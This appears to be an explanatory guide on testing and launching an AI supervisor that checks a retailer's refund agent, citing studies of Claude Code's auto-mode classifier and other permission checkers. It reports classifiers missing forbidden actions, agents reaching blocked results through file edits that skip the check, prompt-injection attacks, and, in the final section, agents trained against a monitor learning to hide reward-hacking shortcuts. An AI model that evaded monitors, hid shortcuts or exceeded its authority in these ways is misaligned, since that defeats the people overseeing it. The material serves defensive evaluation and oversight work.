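LiveKit's instruction not to accuse the caller is sensible while a fraud flag is only a suspicion. But staying silent becomes unfair once the flag delays or prevents a payment, because the customer can't correct a mistake they don't know about. When Microsoft concludes that a business customer has abused its AI service, it emails the customer and, except in severe or repeated cases, usually gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem before it considers suspending access. The retailer could do the same before it closes an account.

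The law may require some appeals. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and when it allows such decisions, it generally requires a way to obtain human review. A delayed 40-dollar refund might not be significant enough, but a closed account could be.

Holds also need a deadline, or they will become refusals when reviewers are busy. Suppose nobody has checked a 40-dollar refund after two days, and 15% of such flags are right. At the earlier costs, paying the refund would lose 6 dollars on average and refusing it would lose 17, so the retailer should pay, as long as the hard rules cap each customer's total. Account changes should stay on hold, because one wrong change can cost far more.

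Many people won't argue over 40 dollars, so the number of appeals is a poor measure of wrongful refusals. The retailer should also have someone check a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. Appeals should go to someone who didn't make the original decision, has evidence that the supervisor lacked, and can pay outside the rules. For the customer whose headphones failed after 11 months, that person could find the recording of the phone call, hear the employee promise the refund, and pay it.

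## Testing the supervisor before and after launch

An appeal corrects a mistake only after it has affected a customer, and only if the customer complains. The retailer can find many mistakes earlier by giving the supervisor test conversations for which people already know the right verdict. The retailer should test the hard rules first, because they limit the loss when every other check fails.

### Run every branch of the hard rules

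Engineers can start with a refund that the program should pay, then change only the account, only the delivery date, and only the amount in separate tests. The program should refuse each changed request. If a test case breaks two rules, one of them could be faulty without anyone noticing, because the other would still stop the payment. The engineers should also send two simultaneous requests for the same order, and make the payment system time out after it has paid.

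*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of whether workplace agents stay within their authority, ran similar checks on its own scoring code. Researchers took records that the code should accept, marked them unauthorised without changing anything else, and confirmed that the code then rejected them. But they found that 22 of the 142 tasks had no check for harm in the version where the agent was authorised. Because code can pass every test of its existing rules and still lack a rule, a tester should also try to give away 40 dollars through every other tool the agent has, including store credit, replacements and order edits.

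### Plant known violations

To measure the catch rate, the retailer can plant known violations among harmless conversations and count how many the supervisor flags. If it flags 170 out of 200, the measured catch rate is 85%. With *p* as the measured rate and *n* as the number of planted cases, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15/200) = 0.049.

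The true catch rate for violations like these is therefore probably between 80% and 90%, a margin of five points either way. Halving that margin would take four times as many cases. If the 200 cases are split evenly among four kinds of violation, the margin for each kind is about ten points, so a retailer that is especially worried about account takeovers should plant 200 of those alone to keep the margin at five.

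Measuring the false-alarm rate takes many more conversations. At a rate of 1%, 200 harmless conversations would produce only about two false alarms. The retailer needs about 9,500 to measure the rate to within 0.2 percentage points, or about 2,000 flags a month at its volume. It can use ordinary past conversations and have people check only the hundred or so that the supervisor flags. Some of those flags will be correct, because about 19 of the 9,500 conversations will contain unnoticed violations.

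The choice of violations affects the result as much as their number. The retailer can use real violations, but it has only the ones that somebody noticed. Anthropic's collection of 52 real cases of its coding agent going too far probably lacks the cases that are hardest to spot, because they came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it. Invented violations avoid this problem but can be too obvious. A good compromise is to take a real refund conversation and change one record, for example by deleting the warehouse scan that showed the headphones had come back.

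### Change the facts but not the words

The supervisor should flag the edited conversation and allow the original, even though the customer and the agent write exactly the same words in both.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, used pairs like this to test automated approval of coding agents' commands. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a "safe twin" with the same request and command, but the command ran a harmless program. Systems that judged only the text blocked the dangerous commands and their safe twins alike. The researchers' system first ran each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and looked at what it did. With this system, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with at least 35.3% with the six existing systems. The researchers' system also blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins. The researchers designed the tasks to hide harm from anyone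 reading the text, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary commands.

The retailer should count a pair as correct only if both verdicts are right. A supervisor that flags everything gets half of the individual conversations right but none of the pairs. In *DEPUTYBENCH*, the starting text was identical in 140 of the 142 pairs, so a judge that read only that text and always gave the same answer to the same input would fail all 140. Random guessing would pass about a quarter of them.

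### Change the words but not the facts

The retailer can then test how far customers and the agent can manipulate the supervisor. For each planted violation, a tester writes a second version with the same facts but different wording. The customer might sound more confident or write more, or the agent might give a smoother explanation. Another person has to confirm that the facts haven't changed, because a version that adds a mention of a photograph, for example, changes the evidence as well as the style.

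Suppose the retailer tests 200 violations this way and gets the following results:

| | Persuasive version flagged | Persuasive version missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain version flagged** | 130 | 40 |
| **Plain version missed** | 8 | 22 |

The verdict changed in 48 pairs, or 24%, and the catch rate fell from 85% to 69%. Both measures belong in the test report, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the catch rate. If 24 pairs had changed each way, the catch rate would have stayed at 85% despite the 48 changed verdicts.

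Some verdicts change even when the wording stays the same. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports three sets of verdicts from Claude Code's checker on the same 24 forbidden actions. The checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. The retailer should therefore also submit the plain versions twice. If, for example, exact repeats change the verdict in 6% of cases and persuasive wording changes it in 24%, the wording probably accounts for most of the 24%.

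Genuine claims need the same test. A tester can rewrite honest customers' complaints with poor spelling or an angry tone and count the new false alarms.

### Why auto mode has so many miss rates

Claude Code's auto mode shows how much a miss rate depends on the test. Anthropic's published miss rate of 17% comes from 52 real cases, so the plausible range is about 9% to 30%.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026), an independent stress test of Anthropic's auto mode, found that it missed 81% of forbidden actions overall. The test gave an agent 128 tasks with a clear purpose but deliberately vague limits, such as cleaning up files without saying exactly which ones. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 36.8% were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting its classifier. Anthropic exempted these edits because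 developers can review them through version control. But when the command the agent expected to use was unavailable, it often got the same result by editing a file. The classifier checked the other 160 actions, missing 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocking 31.9% of the permitted ones.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested it again, partly with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Misses fell from 12% to 7% across the shared and unseen attacks together. Anthropic reports that, among the unseen attacks, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The retailer should therefore rerun all its tests after a fix,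 not just the cases that prompted it.

| Test | Cases | What counts as a miss | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 52 real unwanted actions | Classifier allows the action | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, whole system | Forbidden actions in 128 vague tasks | Action goes ahead, checked or not | 81% |
| Ji and colleagues, classifier only | The forbidden actions that the classifier saw | Classifier allows the action | 70% |
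| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | 24 forbidden actions in the same vague tasks | Classifier allows the action | 54% |
| Apollo Research, before and after the changes | Synthetic attacks in real sessions | Classifier allows the action | 12%, then 7% |

This table can't show whether auto mode improved between April and August, or which test gives its real miss rate. The tests used different kinds of violation and different versions of the product, and only one of the figures includes actions that bypassed the classifier. Apollo's two figures can be compared because they come from the same testing programme, but Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 17% and 81% to a different workload and don't see it as a contradiction.

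The mix of cases alone can produce a gap like this. Suppose a supervisor misses 5% of obvious violations and 70% of ambiguous ones. Its overall miss rate is 18% if 80% of the test cases are obvious, and about 64% if only 10% are. The retailer should report a separate rate for each kind of violation, then weight the rates by how often each kind occurs.

### Find out why the supervisor missed a case

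Yang and colleagues reran the 128 vague tasks on three coding products and investigated the misses. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the agent's tool results. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership.

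When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the three products' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The share of permitted actions that Claude Code's checker blocked also fell, from 42% to 2%. The researchers took the added rules from the answer key, so a company that writes its own, less complete rules should expect a smaller improvement.

For each miss, the retailer should first check whether the supervisor had the relevant rule and records. If the policy leaves out the rule that store credit counts as a refund, a better model won't fix the problem.

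The supervisor's stated reasons can also show that it detected a problem but approved the action anyway. After Yang and colleagues added the rules, the checker in OpenAI's Codex correctly judged that the user had not clearly authorised 76 of 84 forbidden actions. It still approved 16 of them, nearly always commenting that the action was small or reversible. A refund supervisor could similarly detect a contradictory story but approve the refund because it was only 40 dollars. The retailer can prevent this by having the supervisor report whether a rule applies and having ordinary code decide how to handle small amounts.

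### Launch in stages

The supervisor should first run on live conversations without acting on its verdicts. The retailer can then let it act in stages. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends a gradual launch for agents in general in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Companies can initially limit who uses an agent, which tools it has, or which systems it can reach. IMDA's examples include starting with trained users and with lower-risk internal systems.

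The retailer can't train its customers, but it can limit the agent's tools. The agent might begin by looking up orders, then issue refunds of up to 20 dollars, and change delivery addresses only after both have gone well. The retailer could also start with 1% of its customers. That would produce 10,000 conversations a month, about 20 of them with violations. The retailer would quickly notice if there were many false alarms, but 20 violations are too few to measure the catch rate, so a first month without apparent problems is weak evidence that the supervisor works.

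IMDA also recommends setting alert thresholds, such as for attempts at unauthorised access or too many repeated tool calls in a set time. Companies can add statistical methods that look for unusual behaviour, or use agents to monitor other agents. The response should depend on the risk. A low-priority alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a high-priority one might stop the agent until a person has looked at it. For a catastrophic fault, the company may need to shut the agent down and switch to a fallback. IMDA advises companies to prioritise monitoring high-risk activities, such as payments and database changes, and to audit their human reviewers as well as their agents.

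The framework gives no numerical thresholds, so the retailer has to set its own. A supervisor with an 85% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 390 flags a day. The retailer should investigate a drop to 100 flags a day as seriously as a rise to 1,000, because a supervisor that has stopped receiving the company records might stop flagging conflicts with them. IMDA updated the framework in May 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the new version adds case studies, including some on systems with several agents and on people's tendency to trust automation too much.

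### Audit what the supervisor lets through

Planted cases measure the catch rate only for violations that the testers thought of. After launch, a random audit of the conversations that the supervisor didn't flag can find the others.

If auditors read 3,000 of these conversations and find no violations, the true violation rate is probably below 0.1%. At a true rate of *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.1%. In general, finding no violations in *n* random cases gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the violation rate, at 95% confidence.

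That 0.1% limit still allows almost 1,000 missed violations among the retailer's roughly 988,000 unflagged conversations a month. If the supervisor correctly flags 1,700 violations and misses 1,000, its catch rate is 63%. Even at the expected 85%, it would miss 300 violations a month, and an audit of 3,000 conversations would have about a 40% chance of including none of them.

The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise every violation. If they catch only 70%, reading 3,000 conversations is equivalent to reading 2,100 perfectly, and the upper limit rises to 0.14%. The retailer can measure their catch rate by planting some violations in the audit queue without telling the auditors which ones. At five minutes each, the 3,000 reviews would cost about $5,400 in wages.

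Planted tests that find no misses also need an upper limit on the miss rate. *CLARA* (2026) tested a system that asks for clarification when a question about cancer genetics is ambiguous. The system missed none of the 60 questions that needed clarification, and the paper reports an upper limit of 5.96%. The paper's method is slightly stricter than the rule above, which gives 5%. The system also asked for clarification unnecessarily in 21.7% of the other cases.

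Repeating the same attack can make the upper limit on an attack success rate look lower than it is. Anthropic commissioned a test in which Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each on coding agents running in auto mode, using instructions planted in material the agents read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. If all 720 were independent, the upper limit on the success rate for each model would be about 0.4%. But ten attempts at one attack may nearly always end the same way, which would make the evidence closer to 72 tests and the limit about 4%. The test also provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode added, since the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models without it.

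### Repeat the tests when something changes

A new supervisor model needs the full set of tests, including those for false alarms, because the miss rate alone can make a bad replacement look like an improvement. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checker model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, the checker's misses fell from 10 out of 24 to one. But the new model had refused every request in the checker's second stage, so Claude Code blocked those actions by default. In a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the number blocked rose from 23 to 134.

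A new model for the customer-facing agent can also change the supervisor's results, because a different agent makes different mistakes. On the same 128 tasks, the agents in the three coding products submitted 24, 84 and 35 forbidden actions to their checkers. The retailer should test the agent and the supervisor together whenever it replaces either one.

Changes to the policy can make the test answers wrong. If the retailer extends its return period from 30 days to 60, a refund on day 45 is no longer a violation. Code can recalculate the right answers for hard rules, but a person has to check the answers for soft ones.

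Customers change their behaviour without warning, so the retailer needs a regular supply of new test cases. It can add each violation that an audit or complaint uncovers to the test set. But once engineers have used a case to improve the supervisor, a correct verdict on it is weak evidence that the supervisor will catch the next trick. The retailer should withhold some of the new cases from the engineers, as Apollo did, and report the results on those separately.

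### Don't train the agent to avoid flags

If a company trains its agent on flagged conversations, the agent can learn to avoid flags instead of violations.

Google measured a similar effect in a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. Words associated with shortcuts (ways to get a good score without properly doing the task) became 61% less common, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

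A supervisor that relied entirely on the model mentioning its shortcuts could have caught at most 89% of them at the start of training and 64% at the end. It would also have raised fewer flags, which a manager could easily have mistaken for better behaviour.

The run didn't contribute to any production model. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the change. An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, found that including a monitor's verdicts in training could make coding agents more capable and better behaved, but reports this benefit only for light training. Neither experiment involved customer service. A retailer that rents its model may never train it, but choosing the agent's instructions by how many flags they produce carries the same risk.

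The retailer can use confirmed violations to find and fix causes, such as an unclear returns policy or a tool that lets the agent do too much. It shouldn't reward the agent for a low flag count, and it should keep the random audit's verdicts out of the agent's training. The retailer can then still use the audit to tell whether the agent is breaking fewer rules or has only learned to avoid flags.
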